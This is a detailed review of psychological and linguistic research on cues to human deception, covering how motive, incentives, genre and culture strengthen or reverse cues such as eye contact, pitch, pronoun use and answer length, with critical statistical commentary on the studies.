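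Cues that are weak individually might still predict deception better in combination. Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, collected 144 samples in which researchers had predicted deception from at least two cues, and about eleven on average. The multiple correlation *R* averaged 0.52, on a scale from 0 (the cues jointly predict nothing) to 1 (they predict deception perfectly).

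Part of that figure is an artefact of fitting. The researchers in each sample knew who had lied and chose the weights that best reproduced the known answer. With eleven worthless cues and 64 messages, this procedure gives an *R* of about 0.4 on average. Hartwig and Bond corrected for the problem with a formula that estimates how well the weights would do on new messages, which lowered *R* to 0.42. They then converted the result in two steps:

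- *d* = 2*R* / √(1 − *R*²) = 0.93
- accuracy = Φ(*d*/2) = 68%

The second step assumes equal numbers of lies and truths, bell-shaped score distributions, and a cut-off halfway between the two averages. A *d* of 0.93 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74, the scale used for probes.

Hartwig and Bond wanted to know whether critics were right that laboratory lies are too trivial to reveal anything about serious ones. They found no significant difference for any condition they compared, here with the uncorrected *R*:

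| Condition | *R* |
|---|---|
| High, moderate or no special motivation | 0.55, 0.48, 0.54 |
| Strong emotion or none | 0.55, 0.51 |
| Lies about feelings or about facts | 0.56, 0.52 |
| Monologue, interview or free interaction | 0.52, 0.52, 0.54 |
| Students or other people | 0.50, 0.55 |

The highly motivated group contains only 16 samples, but most of its lies were real attempts to cover up a crime. Hartwig and Bond attribute the steadiness to pressure affecting innocent and guilty speakers alike, which changes the behaviour of both without widening the gap between them.

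The method cannot provide evidence for universal cues, because every sample had its own weights. Suppose liars in one experiment give much shorter answers than truth-tellers (*d* = −0.93) and liars in another give much longer ones (*d* = 0.93). An equation fitted separately to each experiment would be 68% accurate in both, but the weights from the first would be only 32% accurate in the second. *R* can never fall below zero, so the averages in the table would be the same even if every cue were reversed. Hartwig and Bond say that identifying which cues appear under which conditions was outside the scope of their study.

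The same feature undermines one of their comparisons. They report that lie detectability varies less from sample to sample than the effects in 300 of 355 other research literatures in social psychology. But effects in those literatures can change sign, which adds a great deal of variation that *R* cannot capture. Even when measured by *R*, detectability varied between samples. About 62% of that variation was beyond what chance would explain, and their estimate of the size of this real variation implies that the middle two-thirds of true values of *R* run from about 0.38 to 0.64.

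A proper test keeps the weights fixed and applies them to new liars. The psychologist Leanne ten Brinke has done this for one kind of high-stakes lie, public appeals by people who may be murderers. UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think* reports that her earlier research combined a raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words and tentative phrases such as "I guess" to predict truthfulness with 90% accuracy. The same combination failed to pick out the deceptive appeals in new cases, even though both sets of speakers were making the same kind of appeal with a similar motive.

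## How motivation strengthens or reverses human cues

A change of motive cannot explain why ten Brinke's cues failed on new appeals, but psychologists have long expected motives to affect cues. In most theories of deception, a cue is a side effect of something the liar feels or does, such as being afraid or thinking hard, and what the liar feels or does depends partly on the reason for the lie.

### Theories that link motives to cues

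In 1981 Miron Zuckerman, Bella DePaulo and Robert Rosenthal named four processes that could give a liar away. Each predicts something about particular cues:

| Process | Why lying might involve it | Prediction for one cue |
|---|---|---|
| Arousal | The body reacts to the risk of being caught | Higher pitch of voice |
| Emotion | Liars may feel guilt, fear or shame | Less eye contact |
| Mental effort | Liars have to invent a story and keep it consistent | More "um" and "uh" |
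| Attempted control | Liars try not to look like liars | Less "um" and "uh" |

None of these processes is unique to lying, and the last two, effort and control, have opposite effects on the same cue. Loy, Rohde and Corley (2018), in *Cues to Lying May be Deceptive*, cite evidence for both effects. People doing mentally demanding tasks speak more slowly and pause more, but a convicted murderer said "um" less often in false statements than in true ones. A motive could therefore reverse the cue by changing the balance between effort and control. A dinner guest giving a stock compliment has little to invent and little need to control their behavior, while a burglary suspect may have to invent a lot and control their behavior closely.

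The psychologist Paul Ekman argued that each emotion leaves its own traces. A liar who fears discovery should speak at a higher pitch, but one who feels guilty should speak at a lower pitch, so the cue could reverse between two equally upset liars. The emotion that a liar has to fake also matters. *When is Deceptive Message Production More Effortful than Truth-Telling?* (Burgoon, 2015) describes an analysis of people who feigned distress over their missing children. They had difficulty faking sadness and let expressions of happiness slip. A smile is suspicious in that situation because the lie requires grief, but it is expected from a guest who praises a meal.

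David Buller and Judee Burgoon, in their interpersonal deception theory, classified motives for lying as instrumental (to gain or avoid something tangible), relational (to protect a relationship) or identity (to protect the image the liar presents). The burglary suspect has an instrumental motive and the dinner guest a relational one. A clerk who tells his old classmates that he runs the company he works for has an identity motive. Buller and Burgoon think liars strategically watch the listener for suspicion and adjust their behavior. They expected people lying for their own gain to show more involuntary signs, such as fidgeting, than people lying for someone else's benefit.

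DePaulo's later account starts from everyday lies, which people mostly tell to avoid embarrassment or make a good impression. These lies cause little guilt or anxiety, so DePaulo expected their cues to be faint. Cues should be stronger when being believed reflects on the kind of person the liar is, because the liar then tries harder and the performance looks more laboured. On this self-presentational account, a threat to the liar's identity should lengthen the pause before an answer more than a cash prize does.

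### Incentives, identity and transgressions

In the 2003 meta-analysis *Cues to deception*, DePaulo and colleagues tested these expectations by dividing the studies into groups. They first compared experiments that gave speakers an incentive to be believed with experiments that did not. The last two columns convert each *d* into the number of pairs, out of 100 pairs of one liar and one truth-teller, in which the liar shows more of the behaviour.

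| Cue | *d*, no incentive | *d*, incentive | Pairs, no incentive | Pairs, incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch of voice | −0.02 | 0.59 | 49 | 66 |
| Eye contact | 0.09 | −0.15 | 53 | 46 |
| Filled pauses ("um", "uh") | 0.09 | −0.13 | 53 | 46 |
| Other speech disturbances | 0.13 | −0.10 | 54 | 47 |

Pitch is useless as a cue without an incentive but becomes one of the stronger human cues with one, so the pooled value of 0.21 describes neither group of studies. Unlike pitch, the other three cues change sign.

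Eye contact shows how an average can hide this. The pooled figure comes from 32 estimates, 20 without an incentive and 12 with one. Counting each estimate equally gives:

(20 × 0.09 + 12 × (−0.15)) / 32 = (1.80 − 1.80) / 32 = 0

The published pooled value is 0.01, which differs slightly because of rounding and because larger studies get more weight. The heterogeneity statistic for eye contact was only a little above what chance would produce. This is expected, because a difference of 0.24 between the averages of two groups of this size adds a standard deviation of only about 0.12 to the true effects, a third of the rough figure for details. A near-zero average with modest heterogeneity is therefore compatible with a small reversal.

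The reversal has very little practical value. Someone who always picks the speaker with less eye contact as the liar would be right in 54 pairs out of 100 when speakers have an incentive and in 47 when they have none.

No single process explains all the results in the table. Arousal could explain the rise in pitch, which people find hard to control. Attempted control could explain why liars with an incentive speak slightly more fluently than truth-tellers, but not why the meta-analysis found that they make less eye contact. Most people can control where they look, and the popular belief that liars avoid eye contact gives liars a good reason to maintain it, so attempted control should lead to more eye contact under an incentive.

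DePaulo and colleagues also separated incentives by type. Some experimenters offered money or another material reward, while others tied success to the speaker's identity, for example by presenting skill at deception as a sign of ability. Liars took longer to answer than truth-tellers when the incentive was tied to identity (*d* = 0.36, meaning the liar would be slower in about 60 of 100 random pairs of a liar and a truth-teller), but not when it was material (*d* = −0.01).

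This supports the self-presentational account and helps explain why the delay before answering averaged almost zero but varied so much between studies. It is also the closest the 2003 results come to comparing motives. Here the cue is motive-specific because it disappears under one kind of incentive, though it does not reverse.

Cues were stronger for lies about transgressions, such as stealing or cheating, than for lies about other things. People who lied about transgressions appeared more nervous than truth-tellers, blinked more, and moved their feet and legs less. Guilt or fear of punishment would explain this, but so would the transgression itself. If the liars in an experiment have taken money and the truth-tellers have not, the two groups differ in what they did as well as in whether they are lying. A thief who confessed might look just as nervous, so an experimenter would need some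 truthful confessions to tell how much of the nervousness comes from lying.

### How strong the evidence for reversal is

The differences between conditions are significant, but most of the effects within a single condition do not differ significantly from zero. The clearest exception is pitch with an incentive, and pitch does not reverse between conditions.

These two facts are compatible. Suppose one set of studies gives a *d* of 0.12 and another gives −0.12, each with a margin of error of 0.16. Neither value differs significantly from zero. The gap between them does, because it is 0.24 and its margin of error is √(0.16² + 0.16²), or 0.23. The true values might be 0.12 and −0.12, which would be a reversal, but they might also be 0.24 and 0, which would mean the cue is present in one condition and absent in the other. Evidence that an incentive changes a cue is therefore weaker evidence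 that it reverses the cue.

The studies with incentives also differed from those without in other ways. The experimenters who offered a reward were not, in general, the ones who offered none, and they may have used different questions, interviewers and types of lie. Any of these could produce the pattern in the table. Loy and colleagues describe two reversals in which the motive is an unlikely explanation:

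- A convicted murderer looked away more when lying than when telling the truth in one police interview, and less in another. The researchers tentatively put this down to the officers' different styles of questioning.
- In an experiment by Vrij and Heaven, speakers hesitated more when they told a complicated lie, such as a made-up reason for stealing a satellite television, and less when they told a simple one about someone's appearance.

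If questioning style and difficulty can each reverse a cue, a comparison between studies has to rule them out before it credits the incentive.

Loy and colleagues varied the incentive within one game. In each of 48 turns, a speaker told a partner which of two pictures hid some treasure, and was free to lie. The partner, who could not see the treasure, guessed where it was. The treasure was worth either 20 points or 5, and the player with more points at the end won £1. The researchers coded 19 possible cues in 24 speakers and found that the treasure's value had no significant effect in any analysis.

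This is only weak evidence against the 2003 results. Fifteen extra points towards a £1 prize may not have made anyone try harder, and 24 speakers are few even when each has many turns. An experiment in which each participant speaks once would need about 545 people in each of four groups (liars and truth-tellers, with and without an incentive), or nearly 2,200 in all, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one for eye contact.

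The incentive comparison in *Cues to deception* mainly concerns the stakes, not the motive, so we can learn little from it about how lying to escape blame differs from lying to please. Burgoon makes the related complaint that experimenters have often created high motivation with large sums of money or the threat of bad consequences, which makes the effects of motivation, incentives and consequences hard to separate.

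### Incentives also change truth-tellers

Because *d* measures the difference between liars and truth-tellers, it can change sign even if the liars' behavior stays the same. Suppose that, without an incentive, liars look at the listener 51% of the time and truth-tellers 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in each group, so *d* is 0.10. An incentive then makes the truth-tellers anxious to seem sincere, and they raise their eye contact to 52.5% while the liars stay at 51%. This changes *d* to −0.15, and a reader of the table might wrongly conclude that the incentive made liars look away more.

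There are good reasons to think motivation affects truth-tellers. Burgoon reports several studies of consequential deception in which highly motivated truth-tellers were sometimes the people most affected. In *Accuracy of deception judgments*, Bond and DePaulo suggest that this happens because people imagine liars as tormented and anxious, and a truth-teller who worries about being believed can come to look that way.

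Liars and truth-tellers given the same incentive may not be equally motivated. In *Factors that facilitate or impair kinesic and vocalic nonverbal behaviors* (2020), people who deceived an interviewer reported more motivation, negative arousal, mental effort and behavioural control than truth-tellers. They also gestured and moved less and used more vocal fillers, which became more common as the interview went on. This pattern suggests that motivation has more than one effect on behaviour. The reduced movement seems to reflect control and the growing number of fillers seems to reflect effort, so the two processes may affect different cues at the same time. Because fillers increased over time, a short recording and a long one could also give different values of *d* for the same lie.

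Some cues may disappear under an incentive because speakers stop producing them. Loy and colleagues cite evidence that a reward can nearly eliminate a speaker's filled pauses. If liars and truth-tellers both stop saying "um", the cue can't distinguish them, whatever the liars are feeling.

### The motivation impairment hypothesis

DePaulo and co-workers predicted in the 1980s that the harder people try to lie, the more likely they are to fail. Burgoon and Floyd (2000), in *Testing for the Motivation Impairment Effect during Deceptive and Truthful Interaction*, describe the reasoning. Strong motivation increases arousal and makes liars try harder to control themselves. The extra effort can improve their words, but their movements and tone of voice are harder to control and give them away. Highly motivated liars should therefore be easier to catch than unmotivated ones when the listener can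 see or hear them, but harder to catch from a transcript alone.

Motivation impairment is hypothesized to affect only the nonverbal side of lying. This distinguishes it from choking under pressure, which would affect a nervous truth-teller or a pianist as much as a liar.

The 2003 results give it mixed support. The increase in pitch under an incentive is the kind of leak it predicts, but liars with an incentive had slightly fewer speech disturbances than truth-tellers. A listener who takes hesitation as a sign of lying would therefore find these liars more believable.

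Burgoon and Floyd object that many experimenters never measured the liars' behaviour. The experimenters measured how often listeners caught the lies and inferred that nonverbal behaviour had given the liars away. But listeners might catch more lies because they have become more suspicious of everyone. Suppose they suspect 45% of lies and 35% of truths when speakers have no incentive, and 55% of lies and 45% of truths when they have one. The listeners now catch ten more lies in every hundred, which looks as if the incentive impaired the liars. But they also wrongly suspect ten more truths in every hundred, so their overall accuracy is 55% in both conditions, and lies are no easier to distinguish from truths. *Accuracy of deception judgments* found this general suspicion towards speakers who are motivated to be believed.

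Most experimenters also did not check whether the speakers they tried to motivate were more motivated than the others. Some definitions of motivation include arousal or emotion, which makes the hypothesis circular, because signs of arousal then count as proof that a speaker is motivated and cannot also be a consequence of motivation.

Reviewers disagree about whether the combined evidence shows that motivation makes lies easier to detect. Loy and colleagues cite an analysis by Bond and DePaulo of 20 studies, in which lies were easier to classify when speakers were motivated. Burgoon cites one meta-analysis in which high motivation affected liars and truth-tellers equally, and another in which highly motivated lies were neither more nor less detectable than other lies. The second result agrees with the steady multiple correlations that Hartwig and Bond reported, though these correlations cannot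 show whether individual cues changed sign.

Burgoon and Floyd ran their own test with data from 64 students who talked in pairs about five topics. Some were paired with a friend they had known for at least six months and others with a stranger. The researchers assumed that people would be more motivated to deceive a friend successfully, because getting caught would have worse consequences, and they also asked each speaker about their motivation. Motivation often improved verbal and nonverbal performance, whether the speaker was lying or telling the truth.

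This contradicts both parts of the hypothesis, but the design has weaknesses. Friends differ from strangers in more than motivation; for instance, they share habits of conversation, which could make anyone perform better. The researchers also did not assign people to feel more or less motivated, so socially skilled speakers may simply have reported more motivation. The data came from an experiment with a different main purpose, and 64 people are too few to rule out a modest impairment of a single cue.

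Burgoon later suggested a compromise, based on research on performing before an audience, that motivation should help with well-practised behaviour and interfere with unfamiliar behaviour, until emotion becomes strong enough to disrupt both. A practised salesman could become smoother as the commission grows, while someone telling their first serious lie to the police could lose composure. The same incentive could therefore shift a cue in opposite directions in two liars who have the same motive but different amounts of experience.

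### Lying for oneself and for others

Even a perfect experiment on reward size would not show whether selfish lies look different from kind ones. Research on how quickly people lie provides some evidence about one cue, the delay before answering.

Burgoon reviews experiments in which people were likely to gain personally from cheating. When a self-serving lie was easy to think of and people had little time to reflect, they could tell it faster than the truth. Honesty took longer because it meant resisting temptation. In that situation, hesitation points to an honest speaker, which is the reverse of the usual expectation.

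Kind lies can be quick too. Burgoon gives the example of a doctor who may find it much harder to tell a dying patient that there is no hope than to pretend there is some. A listener who treated hesitation as a sign of deceit would distrust the doctor who told the truth. The selfish cheat and the kind doctor may both answer faster when lying, despite their opposite aims, which suggests that the ease of the lie matters at least as much as who benefits.

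Burgoon also describes a finding that compares motives. When experimenters made people's social bonds salient, people lied faster to benefit their group than to benefit themselves. But this finding compares only two kinds of lie, so it doesn't show whether delay distinguishes lies from truths better under one motive than the other. For example, if people took 1.0 second to lie for the group and 0.8 seconds to tell the truth in the same situation, and 1.4 and 1.2 seconds when acting for themselves, lying would add 0.2 seconds in both cases. Delay would then be an equally good cue under both motives, even though group-serving lies are faster.

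An experiment could separate the effect of motive from the effect of how easy the lie is by having people tell the same lie for different motives. Participants could roll a die in private and report the number, with high numbers earning the same sum either for themselves or for a friend. In each condition, the experimenter would compare how quickly they gave false reports and honest reports of equally high rolls. If false reports were faster than honest ones when the speaker was paid, but slower when the friend was paid, the case that motive had reversed the cue would be much stronger.

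## How the purpose and genre of a lie change its wording

Researchers can use computers to count the words in lies people told for their own reasons, such as those on dating sites and in presidential speeches. These counts have revealed some of the clearest cases in which a cue to human deception reverses from one setting to another. Liars say "I" less than truth-tellers in some settings and more in others. They also write more than truth-tellers in online conversations but say less in interviews.

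### How word-counting studies work

The most common program is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC). Its 2001 version has a dictionary of 2,000 words sorted into 72 categories, such as first-person pronouns and negative emotions. The program calculates the percentage of a text's words that fall into each category. Researchers compare the average percentages for lies and truths and express the difference as an effect size *d*.

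In a 21-word sentence about the Gulf of Tonkin incident, President Lyndon Johnson claimed that unidentified vessels had approached "our two destroyers". The sentence contains one "I", so first-person singular pronouns make up 4.8% of its words. The only negative emotion word that LIWC, a word-counting program, finds in it is "destroyers". Because LIWC doesn't account for context, a president discussing a naval battle may score as more negative than one discussing the budget, whether or not either is lying.

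In *Lying Words*, Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues (2003) applied LIWC to five sets of true and false statements, some of them opinions on abortion. The analysis correctly classified 67% of the statements when they were all on the same topic. People who misstated their views on abortion used fewer self-references and more negative emotion words than people who gave their real views. The usual explanation is that liars distance themselves from a false statement and feel bad about making it.

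*Are Computers Effective Lie Detectors?* (Hauch, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2015) combined 44 computer-based studies. Hauch's dissertation, *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues* (2015), contains the full analysis. In the dissertation, a positive *d* means that a feature is more common in truths. The signs are reversed below so that a positive value means the feature is more common in lies, as in the earlier tables.

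| Feature | *d* |
|---|---|
| Variety of content words | −0.48 |
| Number of words | −0.24 |
| Exclusive words ("but", "except", "without") | −0.24 |
| All first-person pronouns | −0.14 |
| Tentative words ("maybe", "perhaps") | −0.13 |
| First-person singular pronouns ("I", "me") | No reliable difference |
| Negations ("no", "never") | 0.15 |
| General negative emotion words ("hate", "worthless") | 0.18 |
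| Anger words | 0.27 |

These effects are about as weak as most other human cues. A *d* of −0.24 for length means the truthful statement is longer in 57 out of 100 pairs of one truthful and one deceptive statement. But selective publication may matter less here than for older cues. Twelve features had significantly different effects in published and unpublished studies, and for seven of them the effect was larger in the unpublished studies.

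### Five conditions that change the averages

Hauch and colleagues split the studies by five features of the situation: the kind of event, its emotional tone, the type of interaction, how strongly the experimenters motivated the participants, and whether the participants spoke, typed or wrote by hand. The table gives one result for each.

| Moderator | Feature | Compared conditions |
|---|---|---|
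| Interaction | Number of words | Conversation in person −0.69, online 0.41 |
| Emotional tone | "I", "me" | Negative topic −0.27, neutral topic 0.25 |
| Motivation | Sensory words | High −0.21, none 0.22 |
| Kind of event | Negative emotion words | Personal experience 0.37, attitude: no reliable difference |
| Way of producing the text | Number of words | Handwritten −0.33, typed −0.10 |

The top three rows show reversals. The average for "I" shows no difference between liars and truth-tellers because liars use it less on negative topics, such as wrongdoing, and more on neutral ones. On neutral topics, liars used more "I"s but fewer first-person pronouns overall, a category that also includes "we". Hauch and colleagues suggest that speakers may use "we" to share responsibility. The averages for "I" and for all first-person pronouns may also come from different sets of studies, since some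 researchers reported only one category.

The team tested up to 25 features against six moderators, including the type of software. Of as many as 150 comparisons, seven or eight would be significant by chance. The team found several times that many, so chance cannot explain the whole pattern, though it could explain any single result. The moderators also overlap. The length effect changed direction both in online conversation and with software built specifically to detect deception. If researchers mostly used that software on online messages, the two reversals are the same result.

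Of the five moderators, motivation measures how hard someone tries to be believed, and the other four describe the topic or the setting, so none of them is a motive for lying. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence that the wording of lies depends on circumstances, but it doesn't show that liars with different aims in the same circumstances use different words.

### When lies are longer than truths

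In *On Lying and Being Lied To*, Hancock, Curry and colleagues (2008) predicted that liars would write more in online conversations, even though liars say less in interviews and having to invent a story might limit how much they say. They gave three reasons, taken from an earlier study of email: people who type can plan and edit their messages, false opinions are hard to check and so safe to elaborate, and a liar in a conversation has to keep the other person engaged.

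They paired students who did not know each other and had them exchange instant messages about four topics, such as the most significant person in their lives. One student in each pair lied about two of the topics. Transcripts from 33 pairs gave these averages:

| Writer | Words per topic, truthful | Words per topic, deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Liar | 125 | 156 |
| Partner | 120 | 157 |

Liars wrote more, as predicted, but so did their partners, who were not lying and did not know about the deception. Word counts within a pair were closely correlated (*r* = 0.78). The extra length may therefore come from the conversation that a lie sets off, in which one person elaborates and the other responds. If so, an honest but talkative pair would look just as deceptive by word count.

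In an experiment by Lyn van Swol and colleagues, participants divided money with a partner who did not know the total. They could lie about the amount, leave it out or tell the truth. Outright liars generally used more words than truth-tellers, while people who deceived by omission used fewer. But truthful participants whose partners were suspicious used about as many words as the liars. People seem to have used more words when they needed to persuade someone, which honest people also need to do when others doubt them.

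All the deceivers in this game could gain money by deceiving, so the reversal between outright lies and omissions comes from the type of lie, not the motive. A detector that treats long answers as suspicious would tend to catch the outright lies and miss the omissions.

### The Contextual Organization of Language and Deception framework

David Markowitz and Jeffrey Hancock proposed the Contextual Organization of Language and Deception (COLD) framework in 2019 to explain such reversals. They argue that how deception affects wording depends on three aspects of context: psychological dynamics, pragmatic goals and genre conventions.

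Psychological dynamics are how liars' emotions and mental effort differ from those of truth-tellers. People use more negative emotion words when they give false opinions on abortion, which may reflect guilt or anxiety. They use fewer in false emergency calls, where honest callers are afraid and liars fail to match their distress. Online dating profiles with more inaccuracies also contain fewer negative emotion words.

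The dating result is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers counted words in the "about me" text, which may be true even if the person lied about their height. It is also unclear which part of the framework explains the result. A dater may feel little guilt, want to attract people, or know that profiles are supposed to be cheerful. But honest daters also want to attract people and write in the same genre, so goal and genre can explain a difference between liars and truth-tellers only if liars try harder to attract people or follow the genre's conventions more closely.

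The abortion result has not generalised well even to other false opinions. Hancock and colleagues predicted that people would use more negative emotion words when lying online, but found no change. In the meta-analysis, liars used more negative emotion words when describing personal experiences but not when stating attitudes.

Writers of fake hotel reviews use "I" and "me" more than genuine reviewers, whereas people lying about their views on abortion used these words less than people telling the truth. The liars' motives, or pragmatic goals, may explain the difference. A fake reviewer has to convince readers that the stay took place, and "I" places the writer in the hotel. Someone lying about an opinion has no visit to prove and may prefer to keep a distance from the claim. However, the fake reviews came from people hired to write them and the real ones from hotel guests, so the two groups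 may have written differently for reasons other than honesty.

Genre conventions limit which words can become cues. Scientists rarely write "I" in research papers, so a fraudulent scientist has almost no self-references to remove. Markowitz and Hancock compared the genuine and fraudulent papers of Diederik Stapel, a social psychologist who fabricated data for more than fifty publications. In the fraudulent papers, Stapel overused the terms about methods and investigation that the genre requires, apparently while trying to imitate ordinary science.

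### Six American presidents

Markowitz and Hancock tested the framework on political lies, which keeps the genre roughly constant. They sorted the lies of six presidents by goal and compared them with truthful statements from the same periods:

| Goal | Presidents | Use of "I" and "me" in lies |
|---|---|---|
| Defend a war policy | George W. Bush and his officials, Lyndon Johnson | Lower than in truths |
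| Hide a personal embarrassment | Bill Clinton, Richard Nixon | Higher than in truths |
| Keep a state secret | John F. Kennedy, Ronald Reagan | No significant difference |

The difference in wording between goals was highly significant. Markowitz and Hancock suggest that a president defending a war shifts attention from himself to the country, while one caught in a scandal says "I" to sound sincere and repair his reputation.

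The significance test compares more than 1,100 statements, but the evidence for the reversal comes from only four presidencies, two for each goal. Clinton and Nixon differed from Bush and Johnson in personality, topic and period as well as in their goals. If the goal made no difference, and each president were equally likely to say "I" more or less when lying out of habit, the presidents in each pair would still match each other and differ from the other pair one time in eight (2 of the 16 possible outcomes). About 90% of the statements come from the Bush administration, and only 20 are lies about an embarrassment.

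The truthful statements used for comparison are another problem. For the five presidents other than Bush, the lies average about 105 words and the truthful texts about 2,550. A president's short denial of personal misconduct is almost bound to contain "I", because he is talking about himself, while a long text from the same months can deal with any public business. The higher rate of "I" in the lies might therefore reflect talking about oneself rather than lying, and a true denial of an affair could have just as high a rate.

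A fairer test would compare false denials with true denials of similar accusations. It would also need many politicians, preferably including some who lied for both reasons, so that each person's two kinds of lies could be compared. The presidential study shows that the wording of lies differs between these presidencies, but not that the goal of the lies caused the difference.

### Predicting a reversal or explaining it afterwards

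The framework predicted that lying would affect wording differently depending on the goal, and Markowitz and Hancock found this for three of the four kinds of words they counted. The framework did not predict which goal would raise the use of "I". They called the analysis exploratory and explained the directions of the effects after they had the results.

The same reasoning could have explained the opposite result. A president hiding an affair has good reason to avoid "I" to distance himself from the lie, while one asking the country to trust him about a war might say "I" to sound sincere. Liars in Hauch and colleagues' studies used "I" less on negative topics, which would have suggested the first pattern, but Clinton and Nixon used it more.

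Markowitz and Hancock's best defense is that their framework is a starting point, not a complete theory. Earlier researchers often expected one set of cues to work everywhere. The framework implies that no single set does, a claim that data could contradict. It also implies that researchers should sort lies by goal before averaging them. If the two war presidencies share a pattern, the next lie told to defend a war should show it too, and anyone can test that prediction.

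This is a reasonable defence, but the prediction comes from the earlier lies, not the framework. To predict a reversal for a new goal, researchers need to work out which process will dominate. Hancock and colleagues did this when they reasoned from editing, safety and conversation that lies would be longer, but several of their other predictions failed, including that liars would use fewer exclusive words. The genre part of the framework does better because it implies in advance that a cue will vanish wherever a genre nearly excludes the word, though it doesn't predict the cue's direction.

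Markowitz, Hancock and two colleagues extended the framework in 2023 with individual differences, opportunities to lie and the relationship between the speakers. Each addition is plausible but makes the framework harder to refute. Six aspects with two values each already allow 64 contexts, and a surprising result can always be attributed to one of them. *Context in Communication* (2025) finds the word "context" in over 83% of communication science articles and calls its meaning nebulous.

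Some recent results are consistent with the framework but don't favour it over its rivals. *How Entangled is Factuality and Deception in German?* (2024) examined arguments that people wrote for claims they did or did not believe, and found no correlation between deception and the established cues. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) extended the work to English and again found negligible correlations. In other English collections, a few cues correlated weakly with deception, but they differed from one collection to the next. Supporters of the framework can attribute this variation to differences in context, and sceptics can attribute the cues to how researchers collected the texts, but neither explanation predicts which cue should appear in the next collection.

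In *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025), participants described a real event and then rewrote the account with some lies in it. The deceptive versions contained slightly more words about thinking and memory, and more words that draw distinctions. Hauch and colleagues had found fewer words about thinking in lies, and fewer exclusive words, which also draw distinctions. Mixing lies into a true story may thus reverse cues that come from inventing a whole story. The effects were small and varied with the event. For example, deceptive accounts of ending a long relationship had fewer words about social behaviour than truthful ones (*d* = −0.32), though the margin of error around this estimate extended almost to zero.

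Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Does second language decrease cyber deception?*, made specific predictions from an adapted version of the framework. They asked Chinese participants to judge selfish lies, kind lies and truths in online situations, in either Chinese or English. In an experiment with 120 people, using English made selfish lies more acceptable but not kind ones, so the effect depended on the liar's goal. For two further experiments, they predicted that the language would matter when participants judged what other people do, but not what they themselves should do. They found the opposite, but still conclude that the framework accounts for the findings. They measured attitudes to lying, not the wording of lies, so they did not test the reversals in pronouns and length.

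## Whether cues found in some liars work on others

Researchers have found most human cues to deception in a narrow group of speakers. Li, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *Nonverbal cues to deception* that 117 of the 120 studies in the 2003 meta-analysis *Cues to deception* came from Western countries, and the other three from Japan and Jordan. A cue that held for every motive among American students might still fail on speakers from elsewhere. Researchers can check this by comparing one cue across groups of speakers, or by building a detector on one set of liars and testing it on another.

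### Culture and the direction of a cue

Culture can affect how everyone in a group speaks or how much the group's liars differ from its truth-tellers. Research reviewed in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* suggests that people speaking a second language tend to give simpler, less detailed accounts even when they are honest. An investigator who treats sparse detail as suspicious would therefore distrust honest immigrants, even if lying reduced detail by the same amount in every group.

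Taylor, Larner and colleagues (2017), in *Culture moderates changes in linguistic self-presentation and detail provision when deceiving others*, tested whether the way language changes when people lie differs between cultures. They recruited 320 people from community and religious centres in North West England, 80 from each of four groups: White British, White European, South Asian and Black African. Everyone outside the White British group was a first-generation immigrant. Each person wrote one true and one false account in English, either of a recent experience or of an opinion. Participants expected £5 for themselves and £5 for their centre if they fooled a partner.

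Some of the differences between lies and truths ran in opposite directions at the two ends of the range:

| Feature | Lies in more individualist groups | Lies in more collectivist groups |
|---|---|---|
| First-person pronouns | Fewer | More |
| Third-person pronouns | More | Fewer |
| Perceptual details | Fewer | More |
| Social details | More | Fewer |
| Positive emotion | More | More |
| Negative emotion | Less | Less |

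Taylor and colleagues had predicted the reversals in pronouns and detail. They reasoned that liars from an individualist culture, such as the White British participants, would leave themselves out of the lie, while liars from a collectivist culture would leave out their group. The reversal in perceptual detail is a bigger problem for lie detection, because detail is the best-supported human cue.

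The emotion cues did not depend on culture, although Taylor and colleagues had expected them to. But they were the opposite of the average result in Hauch's meta-analysis, where liars used more negative emotion words. A cue can therefore be consistent across four groups of speakers doing one task and still reverse in other tasks.

The groups were broad. The Black African participants, for example, came from seven countries, with just over half from Zimbabwe. Poor English is unlikely to explain the reversals, since the texts showed no systematic differences between groups in reading level or coherence. However, a trend across four groups is weaker evidence than a reversal, because a cue that faded from strong to absent would also produce a trend.

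Body movement gave a different result. Van der Zee, Poppe and colleagues (2019), in *To freeze or not to freeze*, put 60 South Asian and 30 White British interviewees in suits that recorded the position of 23 joints. Half of the interviewees had played a computer game and handed in a lost wallet, and they told the truth about both. The other half had only read about the game and had taken £5 from the wallet, and they lied about both.

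Liars moved more than truth-tellers. The averages imply a *d* of about 1.2 when interviewees answered questions about the game in reverse order, and about 0.5 when they answered questions about the money in normal order. Van der Zee and colleagues found no evidence that the cue depended on culture. But each combination of interviewer's and interviewee's culture included only about 15 liars and 15 truth-tellers, too few to rule out a moderate difference. Also, the South Asian participants studied or worked at a British university, and scored only slightly higher than the British ones on a questionnaire about collectivist styles of communication.

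The researchers classified 74% of the interviewees correctly from total movement, and 82% from separate measurements of the limbs, head and torso. These figures probably overstate how well the method would work on new people, because the researchers fitted the weights to the same 90 interviewees. Studies also disagree on whether liars move more or less. An earlier motion-capture study found that liars moved less, and so did Sporer and Schwandt's meta-analysis. The liars in the earlier study stood and decided on the spot whether to lie, while those in the suits sat and had time to prepare.

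Li and colleagues studied 50 Chinese adults who were not students, half of whom lied about taking money. The liars touched their own bodies more often than the truth-tellers and looked away from the interviewer for longer. In mostly Western studies, liars and truth-tellers make almost exactly the same amount of eye contact on average. Culture could explain the different result, but so could incentives. Every participant stood to gain money by being believed, and in the 2003 meta-analysis liars with an incentive also made slightly less eye contact than truth-tellers. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it included only one cultural group.

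### A person's own honest baseline

If people differ in how much they normally fidget or pause, an interviewer could record each person answering honestly and look for changes from that baseline. Suppose lying adds one hand movement per minute. Without a baseline, both the differences between people and each person's own variation obscure the extra movement:

*d* = 1 / √(*between*² + *within*²)

Here *between* is the standard deviation of people's usual rates, and *within* is the standard deviation of one person's rate from one conversation to the next. Subtracting an honest recording removes the differences between people. But that recording has random variation of its own, so *within* now counts twice:

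*d* = 1 / √(2 × *within*²)

The table shows two invented cases.

| *Between* | *Within* | *d* without baseline | *d* with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

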